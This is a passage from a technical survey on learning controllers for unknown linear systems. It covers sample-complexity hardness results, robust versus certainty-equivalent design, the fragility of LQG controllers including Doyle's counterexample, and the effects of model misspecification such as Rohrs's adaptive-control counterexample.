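where γ and τ describe, as before, the decay and transient growth of the optimal closed loop. The bound also requires the error to stay within a range where the plug-in gain exists and varies smoothly, which is no obstacle in the one-state example. There 1 − γ is 0.056, τ is 1 and the gain changes at a rate of about 1.8, so the formula gives 0.016, about half the actual tolerance. But γ, τ, ‖B∗‖ and C all describe the true system, so an engineer who could evaluate the formula exactly would have no need to learn the model.

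### Systems that are hard for every method

On some systems neither design rule can succeed without enormous amounts of data. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, start from a system with two states and one input:

A = [ 1  α ; 0  0 ],  B = [ 0 ; 1 ]

The input affects the first state only through the second, which acts on it with strength α. When the first state is positive, the controller must apply a negative input if α is positive and a positive input if α is negative, so the engineer has to know the sign of α. Learning the sign takes more data the closer α is to zero, and without a lower bound on |α|, no fixed amount of data is enough.

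Tsiamis and colleagues exclude this extreme case by requiring every link between states to have strength at least μ. The difficulty can still grow exponentially with the length of the chain that the input has to pass through. If each link in a chain of n states multiplies the signal by μ, the input's effect on the first state is of size μⁿ. With μ = 1/2 and n = 10, this is about 0.001, and the engineer has to detect its sign against noise of size 1.

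The general result uses the controllability index κ, which is the number of steps the inputs need to influence every direction of the state. For μ below one, any method that fails with probability at most δ on every system in the class needs

N σᵤ² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1 − μ)/μ)² log(1/(3δ))

where N is now the number of time steps and σᵤ² limits the average squared input. With μ = 1/2, δ = 0.05 and σᵤ = 1, the bound is about 240 steps for κ = 5, 250,000 for κ = 10 and 260 billion for κ = 20. It holds even if the method chooses its inputs cleverly.

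If a confidence set contains both signs of α, no single gain stabilises every system in it, so a robust design program finds no solution. The plug-in calculation still returns a gain, but with too little data that gain has the wrong sign about half the time.

Tsiamis and colleagues also prove that with random inputs, least squares and the robust synthesis method of Dean and colleagues, the amount of data needed grows at most exponentially with κ. If κ grows only logarithmically with the number of states, the data requirement is polynomial in that number, so a system with many states is not necessarily hard. In the three-state benchmark from the earlier sections, an input acts directly on each state and κ is 1, so growth with κ does not explain why the plug-in design fails there.

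The proof is limited because the noise in its hard example enters only the first state. Noise normally helps identification by exciting the system, and Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether stabilisation could still be exponentially hard if noise reached every state. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* that it can be. They used two systems that differ only in how strongly the input acts directly on the first state, with a strength of zero in one and m in the other. No single gain stabilises both, even when m is exponentially small in the number of states. For one choice of parameters with 10 states, m is 0.002 and a 95% success rate requires about a million time steps if inputs and noise are equally strong.

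Zeng and colleagues also tested certainty equivalence on such a system. They assumed that the engineer knows every coefficient except the one that differs, which makes identification nearly as easy as possible. For each number of states, they ran 200 simulations and recorded how much data the plug-in gain required to stabilise the system in 90% of them. This amount grew exponentially with the number of states, because stabilising the system required an estimate exponentially more accurate than one that was good by ordinary standards.

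Part of this difficulty comes from insisting on a fixed gain. Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier (2026), in *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization*, ask when one controller can stabilise two systems if it is allowed to remember past states. With one state and B = 1, a fixed gain K must keep both A₁ + K and A₂ + K between −1 and 1, so the two coefficients can differ by at most 2. A controller that also uses the previous state,

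uₜ = k₀xₜ + k₁xₜ₋₁

is stabilising if |k₁| < 1 and |A + k₀| < 1 − k₁. As k₁ approaches −1, the allowed difference approaches 4. The same condition covers all the values in between, so one step of memory doubles the width of the interval that a robust design can handle.

A linear controller with enough memory can stabilise both systems in the 2023 pair, where a fixed gain could not. But no linear controller, with or without memory, can stabilise two unstable systems that are identical except that they respond to the input with opposite signs. The same is true of the sign example of Tsiamis and colleagues when the first state is unstable. Zeng and colleagues also point out that memory does not enlarge the set of problems that design methods based on a common Lyapunov function can solve. To benefit from memory, an engineer has to search for the controller in another way, and the search algorithm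 that Zeng and colleagues propose is not guaranteed to find one.

Learning can remain exponentially hard even after the engineer has a stabilising controller. For some systems, Tsiamis and colleagues prove that any learner's regret is at least of order 2^((κ−1)/2) √(T/n), even when noise reaches every state. Their example contains a chain of integrators, in which each state adds up the values of the next. The input's effect here is too strong rather than too faint, because small exploratory inputs accumulate along the chain and add greatly to the regret.

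### Judging a single dataset

The engineer has to decide from one dataset whether to trust the plug-in gain. One check is to keep this gain fixed, draw many models from the confidence set and count how many it fails to stabilise, as Umenberger and Schön did. Another uses the bootstrap that Dean and colleagues proposed for error bounds. The engineer simulates new datasets from the fitted model, computes a new plug-in gain from each and counts how many of these gains fail to stabilise the fitted model.

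The two checks can disagree widely. In Fujinami and colleagues' example with a standard error of 0.02, which takes about 20 experiments, they give these failure rates:

| Estimate Â | Plug-in gain actually stable? | Plausible models that the gain fails to stabilise | Bootstrap gains that fail on the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | no | 5% | 0.4% |
| 1.05 | yes | 0.3% | 4% |

The bootstrap measures how often the whole procedure would fail if the fitted model were true. A model with a coefficient of 1.01 is easier to stabilise than the true system, so the bootstrap estimates the lowest failure rate when the coefficient estimate is dangerously low. Testing the fixed gain on plausible models is a better way to judge whether that gain is safe, but it still estimates only a 5% risk in the case where the gain fails.

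A stricter rule is to use the plug-in gain only if it stabilises every system in the confidence set. This rule would exclude the gain for Â = 1.01, since a margin of two standard errors extends to 1.05. It will also exclude many gains that would have worked, because confidence sets tend to be larger than necessary. *Data-Driven Stochastic LQR Control with Probabilistic Guarantees and Uncertainty Refinement* (2026) reports that a robust method with a nominal 95% guarantee produced stable controllers in all 100 simulated trials. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of this would be only 0.6%.

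All these checks assume that the errors in the estimate are random and centred on zero, which is not the case when the state measurements are noisy. If the engineer measures yₜ = xₜ + vₜ, the same error vₜ affects both the measured state and the apparent noise in the regression, and the estimate is biased however much data there is. In a one-state system with known B∗ the regression converges to

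A∗ · S / (S + V)

where S is the mean squared state and V is the variance of the measurement error. This is always closer to zero than A∗, which for an unstable system is the dangerous direction. In the experiments above, S is about 12. Measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.65 would then push the estimate below 1.016, and the plug-in gain would be unstable even with unlimited data. Ordinary standard errors would give no warning, because they would shrink towards zero around the wrong value.

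Modares's method for unknown noise levels, from the previous section, removes this bias by using the previous measurement as an instrument, a quantity that is related to the current state but not to the current measurement error. If the engineer uses several instruments, such as past inputs and past measurements, the engineer can check whether the restrictions each one places on the model are compatible. If they conflict, some assumption behind the confidence set is false.

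The guarantee requires Gaussian noise and a known set that is certain to contain the true parameters. If the data come from a running controller whose input depends on the current measurement, the input contains that measurement's error, and the engineer has to use only the added exploration signal as an instrument. The previous measurement is a weak instrument when the effect of the system's past states fades quickly.

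### Reducing the need for data or for a safe starting point

If several similar systems are available, the engineer can combine their data. In *Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control*, Fallah, Toso and Anderson (2025) sort systems into groups with similar dynamics, fit one model per group and use the plug-in gain. With M reliable systems in a group, the main term in each system's regret falls by a factor of √M, so 25 systems cut it to a fifth. The method also tolerates a minority of systems that send corrupted data.

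But differences between the systems in a group add a term that grows in proportion to T, and more data doesn't reduce it. In the one-state example, pooled data from similar systems with an average coefficient of 1.01 would give a precise estimate of 1.01, and the resulting gain would destabilise the system at 1.05. Fallah and colleagues protect against such failures by switching back permanently to a known stabilising gain if the state or the learned gain becomes too large. Many learning algorithms for LQR need such a gain from the start, which assumes that someone has already solved the stabilisation problem.

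Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, do without it for a certain class of systems. Their controller initially steers the system towards the behaviour of a stable reference model chosen by the engineer, rather than minimising the LQR cost, and corrects its parameter estimates at every step. Once the data are informative enough, it gradually moves the reference model towards the optimal closed loop.

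The correction is proportional to the prediction error and scaled by the size of the current state and input. When these are large, the corrected estimate would have predicted the last step exactly, unless that estimate lies outside the known limits on the parameters. So as the state grows, it provides the information the controller needs to stop the growth. In the one-state example with known B∗, if the state has reached 100 and the noise is about 1, a single correction brings the estimate to within about 0.01 of A∗. The stability proof does not require exploratory inputs, although the algorithm uses them later to learn the optimal gain.

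The regret bound is comparable to those of earlier methods. In Fisher and Annaswamy's simulations, the regret was similar to that of existing algorithms that had a stabilising starting gain and enough exploration, and much smaller than that of algorithms that lacked either. The bounds on the state hold at all times, but their constants depend on the system, so the state may become large before the controller adapts.

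The method requires known limits on the parameters and, in the simplest case, the sign of each input's effect. It also requires matched uncertainty: the unknown parts of the dynamics must act only in directions that the inputs can reach directly. Many physical systems approximately meet this condition when the time step is short. The condition rules out the hard examples of Tsiamis and colleagues, where the unknown sign belongs to a link that the input reaches only through other states.

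## What changes when the state is only partly observed

So far the controller has known the full state. In LQG control it has only sensor readings and must infer the rest. A vehicle's controller may measure position, for example, and have to work out speed from successive positions. At each step it receives

yₜ = C∗xₜ + vₜ

The matrix C∗ describes what the sensors pick up, and vₜ is Gaussian measurement noise with covariance V.

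### The filter and the regulator

When the engineer knows the system, the optimal controller has two parts. The first is a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate x̂ₜ of the state and corrects it with each measurement:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = A∗x̂ₜ + B∗uₜ + L∗(yₜ − C∗x̂ₜ)

The first two terms predict the next state, and the bracket is the difference between the actual measurement and the expected one. The filter gain L∗ comes from a second Riccati equation, whose solution Σ∗ is the covariance of the error in x̂ₜ:

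Σ∗ = A∗Σ∗A∗ᵀ + W − A∗Σ∗C∗ᵀ(C∗Σ∗C∗ᵀ + V)⁻¹C∗Σ∗A∗ᵀ

L∗ = A∗Σ∗C∗ᵀ(C∗Σ∗C∗ᵀ + V)⁻¹

Here W is the covariance of the noise wₜ. The second part of the controller applies the ordinary LQR gain to the estimate, uₜ = K∗x̂ₜ, which is optimal by the older certainty equivalence theorem.

In the one-state system where every coefficient, weight and noise variance equals 1, the filter equation reduces to Σ² − Σ − 1 = 0, the same equation as for P. The filter gain is 0.618, and each step multiplies existing errors in the state estimate by 0.382. The lowest possible cost is 3.24, twice the cost with full observation.

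### Gain margins and Doyle's counterexample

A loop's gain margin is the range of factors by which one can multiply the control input without making the loop unstable. If an actuator is 20% stronger than the model assumes, the factor is 1.2. The margin measures tolerance to one kind of model error, an error in the estimate of B∗.

In continuous time, LQR has a guaranteed stability margin. Suppose a system has one state, which grows at rate a without control. Optimal feedback changes the rate to −s, where s is larger than the absolute value of a, so the feedback contributes −(a + s). With half the feedback, the rate is (a − s)/2, which is still negative, and stronger feedback lowers it further. The system therefore stays stable when the feedback is multiplied by any factor above one half. The same holds for any number of states, and the loop also tolerates phase shifts of up to 60 degrees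 in each input.

Engineers wanted to know whether any such guarantee survives when a Kalman filter supplies the state. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the question with a two-state counterexample and a three-word abstract: "There are none." In his example, let q be the weight on the state and w the strength of the process noise. The loop becomes unstable once the factor exceeds

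1 + 1/(fd),  f = 2 + √(4 + q),  d = 2 + √(4 + w)

With q = w = 1, the LQG loop is stable only for gain factors between about 0.92 and 1.06. With LQR and the same weights, the loop is stable for any factor above 0.47. As q or w grows, the upper limit for LQG tends to 1, so no positive margin holds for all LQG problems.

The filter is sometimes harmless. In the one-state example above, the loop is stable for factors from 0 to 3.24 with or without the filter.

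The guarantee for LQR also depends on continuous time. In discrete time, with one state and almost no penalty on inputs, the optimal gain is −A∗/B∗. Multiplying this gain by m makes the closed-loop coefficient A∗(1 − m), so the loop is stable only if m is within 1/|A∗| of 1. For A∗ = 10, where the state grows tenfold between measurements without control, m must be between 0.9 and 1.1. Postlethwaite (2000), in the email *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, notes that the margins of sampled LQR designs approach the continuous-time ones as the sampling rate increases.

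### The plug-in guarantee for LQG

When the system is unknown, the engineer has to estimate C∗ as well as A∗ and B∗, and the filter gain also depends on the unknown noise levels. The fact that different matrices can describe the same system also complicates estimation. For example, switching the state from metres to centimetres multiplies B∗ by 100 and divides C∗ by 100 without changing the relation between inputs and measurements.

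Mania and colleagues deal with this by assuming estimates of A∗, B∗, C∗ and L∗ that are all within ε of the true matrices after a suitable rotation or reflection of the state. They prove that the plug-in controller's excess cost is again of order ε². The bound contains Γ∗²⁶, where Γ∗ is here one plus the largest norm among A∗, B∗, C∗, K∗, L∗ and P∗. Their LQR bound for controllable systems contains Γ∗¹⁵.

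In the one-state example Γ∗ is 2.618, so the change of exponent alone makes the bound about 40,000 times larger. The theorem also requires ε to be at most

(1 − γ²)² / (τ⁴ Γ∗¹¹ ‖Q‖)

where γ and τ now describe the decay and transient growth of the regulator and filter together. In the example this is below 0.000025, although the loop would survive a tripling of B∗.

Mania and colleagues argue that their theorem is compatible with Doyle's counterexample because a gain margin is a uniform guarantee, whereas theirs depends on the particular system through quantities such as γ, τ and Γ∗. Every LQG controller tolerates some error, and Doyle proved only that this tolerance can be arbitrarily small.

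### Robust synthesis from inputs and measurements

In *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems*, Zheng, Furieri and colleagues (2020) avoid choosing coordinates by estimating the transfer function. This function describes how much the system amplifies an input and shifts its phase at each frequency, and it doesn't depend on the units chosen for the state. Their ε bounds the H-infinity norm of the estimation error. For a system with one input and one output, this norm is the largest error at any frequency.

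Like Dean and colleagues, they optimise the responses of the closed loop instead of the controller itself. There are now four responses, from disturbances at the input and the sensor to the input and the measurement. Only one of them limits the tolerance, the response U from sensor noise to the input. By the small-gain argument, the controller stabilises every system within ε of the estimate if

‖U‖ ≤ 1/ε

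in the H-infinity norm. A controller that reacts less strongly to its sensors therefore tolerates a larger error in the model.

Zheng and colleagues prove that if ε is below 1/(5‖U∗‖), where U∗ is the response under the optimal controller, the relative excess cost is at most 20ε‖U∗‖ plus other terms of order ε that grow with the system's own gain. They obtain the estimate by applying random inputs in one run of N steps and using least squares to fit the effect of each input on later measurements, up to a chosen delay. The resulting upper bound on the excess cost falls roughly like 1/√N, though, as with LQR, the actual excess cost may fall faster.

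The theorem covers only systems that are stable without control. For an unstable system, the difference between the true transfer function and the estimate can be unstable, which would make ε infinite. *Sample Complexity of the Robust LQG Regulator with Coprime Factors Uncertainty* (2021) extends the approach to unstable systems by writing the transfer function as a ratio of two stable ones and bounding the errors in those.

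### A lower bound for every design rule

Upper bounds can't settle whether some other method would need less data. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, therefore prove a lower bound. They consider any rule that turns N independent experiments into a fixed linear controller. Once N exceeds a burn-in, the rule's worst expected excess cost over a small neighbourhood of the true system is at least

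¼ tr(H FI⁻¹) / N

This bound has the same form as the one for LQR, but H and FI now account for the filter. Certainty equivalence with a maximum likelihood estimate has an expected excess cost of ½ tr(H FI⁻¹)/N as N grows, provided the resulting controllers are stabilising. Therefore, no rule in the class can beat it by more than a factor of two in the long run. The class includes robust and averaged designs and controllers that use a long history of measurements, but not controllers that keep adapting after deployment.

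The proof uses an exact formula for the excess cost, which is the long-run average of

(u − u°)ᵀ(R + B∗ᵀP∗B∗)(u − u°)

where u° is the input that the optimal controller would choose after the same history of inputs and measurements. With full observation u − u° is (K − K∗)x, which gives the LQR formula used earlier. Lee and colleagues then use the Youla parameterisation, a standard way to represent every stabilising linear controller by one stable transfer function. If they set the optimal controller to zero, the excess cost is quadratic in this function, so Van Trees' inequality applies as it did for LQR.

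### An example in which a better sensor makes learning harder

To see how bad the bound can get, Lee and colleagues construct a discrete-time relative of Doyle's example:

A = [ 2  1 ; 0  2 ],  B = [ 0 ; θ ],  C = [ 1  0 ]

Q = W = [ 1  1 ; 1  1 ],  R = V = σ

The only unknown is θ, the strength of the input, and its true value is 1. In this example σ is both the penalty on inputs and the variance of the sensor noise.

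The cost penalises only the sum of the two states. When the penalty on inputs is very small, the controller drives this sum to zero almost at once. Then x₂ = −x₁, so the next value of x₁ is 2x₁ − x₁ = x₁, and the remaining state neither grows nor decays. For small σ, the regulator therefore has one very slow mode, which is multiplied by about 1 − √σ at each step. The filter has a slow mode with the same factor, because the process noise affects both states equally.

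An error in θ excites the two slow modes one after the other. With a single slow mode, the effect of a disturbance after k steps is proportional to (1 − √σ)ᵏ, and the sum of its squares is about 1/(2√σ). With two in series, the effect is proportional to k(1 − √σ)ᵏ, and the sum of squares is about 1/(4σ^(3/2)). Lee and colleagues find that

H ≈ 2048 σ^(−3/2)

for LQG, while the same system with full observation has H ≈ 9/√σ. At σ = 0.0001 these are about 2 billion and 900.

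Under a fixed stabilising controller with no added noise, the information each experiment provides about θ tends to a positive constant as σ shrinks. This information does not offset the growth in H, and the excess cost is proportional to 1/(Nσ^(3/2)), while the optimal cost falls towards 29.

The following values come from solving the two Riccati equations. The last two columns show how much stronger the input can be than in the model before the loop becomes unstable.

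| σ | Optimal LQG cost | Tolerance with full observation | Tolerance of the LQG controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,400 | 32% | 0.69% |
| 0.01 | 51.9 | 9.9% | 0.095% |
| 0.0001 | 30.4 | 1.0% | 0.0012% |

For small σ, the tolerance for error in θ is about √σ with full observation and σ/8 for LQG. A plug-in design that underestimates θ by more than σ/8 applies too much control and destabilises the system. To keep two standard errors within this limit, N has to grow like 1/σ², faster than the Hessian grows.

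Stability is therefore the harder requirement. With σ = 0.0001, when the standard error of θ reaches half the tolerance, the average excess cost estimated from the Hessian is only about 0.04, compared with an optimal cost of 30.4. If σ shrinks while N stays fixed, the plug-in controller will usually fail before this estimate becomes large.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived and has no immediate physical application, but they point to similar sensitivity in systems that respond strongly to inputs in some directions and weakly in others, such as high-purity distillation columns. The effect also does not depend on an unstable system, since they give a variant that is stable without control and has H ≈ 2.53σ^(−3/2).

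### The price of tolerance

A robust design cannot reach the LQG optimum on such systems with much less data. In the stable variant, the norm of U∗ is about 1.5/σ when σ is small. A controller must satisfy ‖U‖ ≤ 1/ε to stabilise every system within ε of the estimate, so even with a perfect estimate, the optimal controller is ruled out until ε falls below σ/1.5. For σ = 0.0001, this threshold is about 0.00007, while the system's largest gain is 2.7. Until ε is that small, a robust design gives a less aggressive controller with a higher LQG cost.

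It may be better to accept that cost. Lee and colleagues mention an old remedy of designing the controller as if there were more noise than there really is. Suppose σ is 0.0001 in the unstable example, but the engineer designs for σ = 0.01, adding both fictitious sensor noise and a larger penalty on inputs. The resulting controller has a cost of 37.2 on the true system, 23% above the optimum, but the loop stays stable when the input is up to 0.095% stronger than expected, instead of 0.0012%. This tolerance is 78 times larger, so the engineer needs about 6,000 times less data to be equally confident of stability.

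More data can't remove that 23% while the fictitious noise stays in the design. An engineer can instead change the objective, for example by using H-infinity control, which minimises the worst amplification of disturbances rather than the average cost. Lee and colleagues also suggest internal model control, which makes the trade-off between performance and tolerance easier to tune. These methods solve a different problem from LQG, so they need not converge to its optimum.

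The lower bound is consistent with all of this because it applies only after the burn-in. Lee and colleagues point out that a rule could ignore the data and always return the same robust controller. Its excess cost would be bounded for every system in a small enough neighbourhood, and with little data it could do better than any attempt to learn the optimum. They don't say when learning becomes the better choice, since their burn-in is not tight. In the example with σ = 0.0001, this happens roughly when the error in θ falls below 0.0012%. The plug-in controller is dangerous before that point, but soon afterwards its cost is much lower than that of the controller designed with fictitious noise.

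### Systems that are fragile under any controller

In the example above, the engineer can buy tolerance with a different controller. This is harder in non-minimum-phase systems, where the measurement first moves in the opposite direction to its eventual response. Classical results limit the robustness of every controller for such systems. Lee and colleagues study

A = [ 1  1 ; θ  1 ],  B = [ 0 ; 1 ],  C = [ −ξ  1 ]

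where θ is unknown with true value 0, ξ is a small known number, and all the cost and noise matrices are identities. If ξ = 0.1 and the engineer applies a constant input of 1 from rest, then without noise the measurement rises to 5.5 after 10 steps, returns to zero after 21 and falls from then on. A controller that trusted the early readings would push in the wrong direction.

The first state reaches the sensor only with weight −ξ, and as ξ goes to zero it becomes invisible. Lee and colleagues find the following orders of growth when the optimal LQG controller itself collects the data:

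| Quantity | Order as ξ → 0 | Effect of halving ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal cost | ξ⁻³ | 8 times |
| Cost Hessian | ξ⁻⁷ | 128 times |
| Information per step | ξ⁻³ | 8 times |
| Lower bound on excess cost | ξ⁻⁴/N | 16 times |
| The same, relative to optimal cost | ξ⁻¹/N | 2 times |

Excess cost naturally grows as a system becomes impossible to observe, but the last row also shows that, for a fixed amount of data past the burn-in, the excess cost from learning grows faster than the cost of control. The information also increases, but far too slowly to offset the growth in the Hessian.

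In another example the Hessian grows while the information shrinks. The system is

A = [ θ  1 ; 0  1 ],  B = [ 0 ; 1 ],  C = [ 1  s ]

with θ = 1 and the same noise hitting both states. The unknown θ affects only the first state. When s is large, the noise in the second state reaches the sensor multiplied by s and masks that effect. As s grows, the optimal cost settles at 28, but the Hessian is about 86s and the information per step about 18.6/s². The data needed for a given excess cost therefore grow like s³. Adding random inputs with a standard deviation of 100 raises the information to about 17,600/s², nearly a thousand times as much, but the growth with s remains.

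The parameter s describes a sensor, which the engineer may be able to choose. Lee and colleagues examine this choice in a version of the system with independent noise in the two states and s between 0 and 3. A larger s lowers both the optimal cost and the sensitivity to errors, but slows learning. They propose choosing s to minimise the sum of the optimal cost and tr(H FI⁻¹)/N. The best s increases with N, so an engineer who expects little data should prefer a sensor that makes the system easier to identify, even if another would allow better control once the model is known. Because the calculation requires the true θ, they suggest using the worst value in a plausible range instead.

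## What changes when the true system is outside the model class

The efficiency results so far assume that some choice of parameters makes the fitted model match the real system exactly, so that the estimation error vanishes as data accumulate. Real machines rarely satisfy this assumption. Actuators respond late, robot arms bend and vibrate, and friction is not proportional to speed. When no model in the class matches the truth, statisticians call it misspecification and control engineers call it unmodelled dynamics, which the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) defines as the case where the plant model lies outside the model set. In this section, δ no longer denotes a failure probability but the size of a model error that more data cannot remove.

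### What the estimate converges to

A misspecified estimate still converges, but to the model in the class that best fits the data. Lee and colleagues point out in their LQG paper that the best fit depends on the policy used to collect the data, and that the remaining error may lie in a direction to which the control cost is very sensitive.

As an example, take the one-state system with all weights and the noise variance equal to 1, but let 30% of each input arrive one step late:

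xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.7uₜ + 0.3uₜ₋₁ + wₜ

The engineer doesn't know about the delay and fits xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ. This model has no place for uₜ₋₁, so the regression attributes the late part of the input to xₜ, as far as the two are correlated. With random inputs, a large previous input tends to come with a large current state, and the estimate of a is too high. Under feedback the inputs oppose the state, and the estimate is too low. With unlimited data, the results are:

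| Source of the data | Fitted a | Fitted b | Plug-in gain | True cost | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, 10 steps from zero | 1.022 | 0.70 | −0.736 | 1.924 | 0.104 |
| Feedback with gain −0.736 and very little noise | 0.912 | 0.70 | −0.610 | 1.855 | 0.035 |

The excess is relative to 1.820, the cost of the best controller, which also uses the previous input. If the whole input arrived on time, 100 experiments of the first kind would leave an expected excess cost of about 0.0005. With the delay, the excess stays near 0.104 however many experiments the engineer runs.

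### A fixed error in a fragile system

The damage from a fixed error depends on the cost Hessian H. Lee and colleagues show this with a variant of their fragile two-state LQG example, in which σ is both the input penalty and the sensor noise variance and H is about 2048σ^(−3/2). The engineer estimates how strongly the input acts on the first state, but wrongly assumes that its effect on the second state is 1 + δ when it is really 1. Least squares finds the first number correctly in the limit, so the final model is right except for δ. For small δ, the excess cost is then about

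½δ²H

at any sample size. If σ = 0.01, an error of 0.01% in the assumed actuator strength costs about 0.01, which is negligible next to the optimal cost of 51.9. If σ = 0.0001, the formula gives about 10 for the same error, a third of the optimal cost.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the excess can become arbitrarily large as σ approaches zero, but the loop can become unstable while σ is still positive. With σ = 0.0001, an actuator 0.01% stronger than the model assumes destabilizes the loop, so the cost is infinite. The controller designed with fictitious noise in the previous section would keep the loop stable.

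### What a confidence set leaves out

It might seem that robust synthesis is the natural defence against a wrong model class, but that depends on what the uncertainty set contains. A confidence set for sampling error shrinks around the best fit whether or not the best fit is right. Suppose the true system is

xₜ₊₁ = 1.5xₜ + 0.5uₜ + 0.5uₜ₋₁ + wₜ

and inputs are free (R = 0). From short experiments with random inputs, the engineer who ignores the delay obtains almost exactly a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. The plug-in gain is −3, which would bring the fitted model to zero in one step. The real system under this gain obeys

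xₜ₊₁ = −1.5xₜ₋₁ + wₜ

and grows by a factor of 1.5 every two steps.

Robust synthesis against the estimation error doesn't help. If the confidence set allows a from 1.4 to 1.6 and b from 0.45 to 0.55, the gain with the lowest worst-case cost is still −3. This gain is certified to stabilize every model in the set, but it doesn't stabilize the real system. Domain randomization, which averages over models from the same set, also fails to account for systems outside it. Schoellig and colleagues similarly warn that Bayesian linear regression gives overconfident uncertainty bounds if the engineer has chosen the wrong basis functions.

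A different set does protect an engineer who knows that the actuator's full strength is 1 and that up to half of its effect may come a step late. A gain of −1.5 stabilises every system in that set, including the real one. The small-gain argument can also cover unmodelled dynamics, because it needs only a bound on the additional disturbance, whatever its source. The fitted two-parameter model cannot supply that bound, so the bound has to come from physical knowledge, a separate test of the actuator, or a richer model.

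Prediction errors can show that the model class is wrong. In this example, they are strongly correlated with the previous input, and an engineer who checks for this can add uₜ₋₁ to the regression and recover the true system. The check works only for effects that the experiment excites. If slow test inputs never excite a vibration, it will not appear in the errors, although a fast controller may excite it later.

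### Adaptive controllers that became unstable

Engineers argued over this problem in the early 1980s. Several groups had just proved that adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters while running, were stable. The proofs assumed that the engineer knew parts of the plant's structure, such as its delay, which had to be a whole number of sampling periods. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) examined what happens when the plant also has unmodelled dynamics and disturbances.

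The later journal paper, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), traces the instability to the rule that updates the parameters. The rule multiplies the control error by another signal from the loop and adds up the products over time. If both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product generally has a nonzero average, so the sum grows without limit even if the error is small. In robust control terms, the update rule has infinite gain. A reference input at certain frequencies can cause this growth, as can a disturbance at any frequency, including a constant disturbance.

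In the plant usually known as Rohrs's counterexample, the engineer's model is dy/dt = −y + 2u. In reality the input first passes through an additional stage with the transfer function

229 / (s² + 30s + 229)

which reacts about 15 times faster than the modelled part and looks safe to ignore. Under feedback u = −ky, the model is stable for every positive k. The real loop becomes unstable when k reaches about 17, and at that point it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second.

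A simplified regulator with a single adaptive gain shows how a disturbance can push k that far. Let the target be zero, let the sensor read y + d, where d is a disturbance, and let k grow at a rate equal to the square of the reading. With a constant d of 0.1, the reading settles near 0.1/(1 + 2k). It never reaches zero, so k never stops rising, and it passes 17 after about eight days. If d is instead a sine wave with amplitude 0.1 at 16.1 radians per second, the loop amplifies it more and more as k rises, and k reaches 17 in about 19 minutes. (Both times assume that k changes slowly compared with the rest of the loop.)

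A fixed gain below 17 would have kept the loop stable, because disturbances do not affect the stability of a linear loop that doesn't adapt. Fitting a model once and then freezing the plug-in gain therefore avoids this drift, but not the effects of a bad fit. Most of the algorithms that Rohrs and colleagues discuss also differ from plug-in LQR in that they adjust the controller's parameters directly. But Rohrs and colleagues extend their conclusions to the self-tuning regulator of Åström and Wittenmark, which computes its controller from an estimated model.

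In the 1983 report version of their paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues wrote that the physical system "will eventually become unstable". By 1985 they had softened this, calling instability likely if engineers implemented the algorithms exactly as published. Others had replied in the meantime that if the inputs excite the system enough, the ideal adaptive loop is exponentially stable and so tolerates some modelling error. Rohrs and colleagues accepted this but warned that the tolerated error may be extremely small. The excitation also has to be at low frequencies, since high-frequency inputs are among those that cause the instability.

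Later results support both sides of this exchange. As *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) recounts, Narendra and Annaswamy proved in 1986 that the signals remain bounded if the excitation is large compared with the disturbance. They also showed that with weaker excitation, the adaptive gain drifts to infinity for some systems and disturbances.

Another remedy, called projection, keeps the adaptive parameters within fixed limits. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) prove in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that projection keeps all signals bounded for any reference input and a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's. In the simplified regulator, a limit of 10 on k would keep the gain well below 17. The engineer can't derive such a limit from the assumed model, which is stable for every positive k, so here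 too the protection depends on knowledge from outside the model. Adaptive control survived the controversy, and a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists various robustness modifications after the counterexample and, later, wide industrial use.

### Regret when the model class is slightly wrong

A wrong model can still be useful if it has few parameters and the engineer has little data. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024) studies this trade-off for LQR. It writes the true system matrices A∗ and B∗ as a weighted sum of p basis matrices, which might describe how a few physical constants enter the equations. The learner has only an approximate basis, perhaps from data on similar machines, and estimates the p weights while controlling the system. The misspecification δ is the distance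 between the spaces spanned by the two bases.

The learner starts from a known stabilising controller, which also serves as its fallback, and updates its plug-in gain after periods of doubling length. With constants left out, the bounds on expected regret are

- log²T + √(pmT) log T + √δ T, if the learner has to add exploration noise;
- log²T + δ²T, if the system's own noise reveals all the weights under both the initial and the optimal controller.

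The last term in each bound grows linearly with T because the model never becomes correct. It is much larger in the first case because the learner keeps the variance of its exploration noise above a multiple of √δ, and this noise alone adds a cost of that order at every step.

Learning all of A∗ and B∗ from scratch gives regret of order √T, which is eventually lower than regret that grows linearly in T. Ignoring constants, √δ T exceeds √T after 1/δ steps, and δ²T exceeds it after 1/δ⁴ steps. These are 10 and 10,000 steps for δ = 0.1, and 100 and 100 million steps for δ = 0.01.

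Simulations of a linearised cart-pole system with 20 matrix entries showed a similar pattern. When the learner needed exploration noise, a misspecification of 0.05 was enough for its regret to soon exceed that of learning from scratch. When it needed no exploration noise, its regret was at first much lower than that of learning from scratch, even with a misspecification of 0.1 to 0.2. The same happened with a basis that was learned from five other cart-pole systems and had a δ of about 0.20. Lee and colleagues note that these simulations violate the theorems' strict conditions on δ and the length of the first period, so they test the predicted trends rather than the guarantees.

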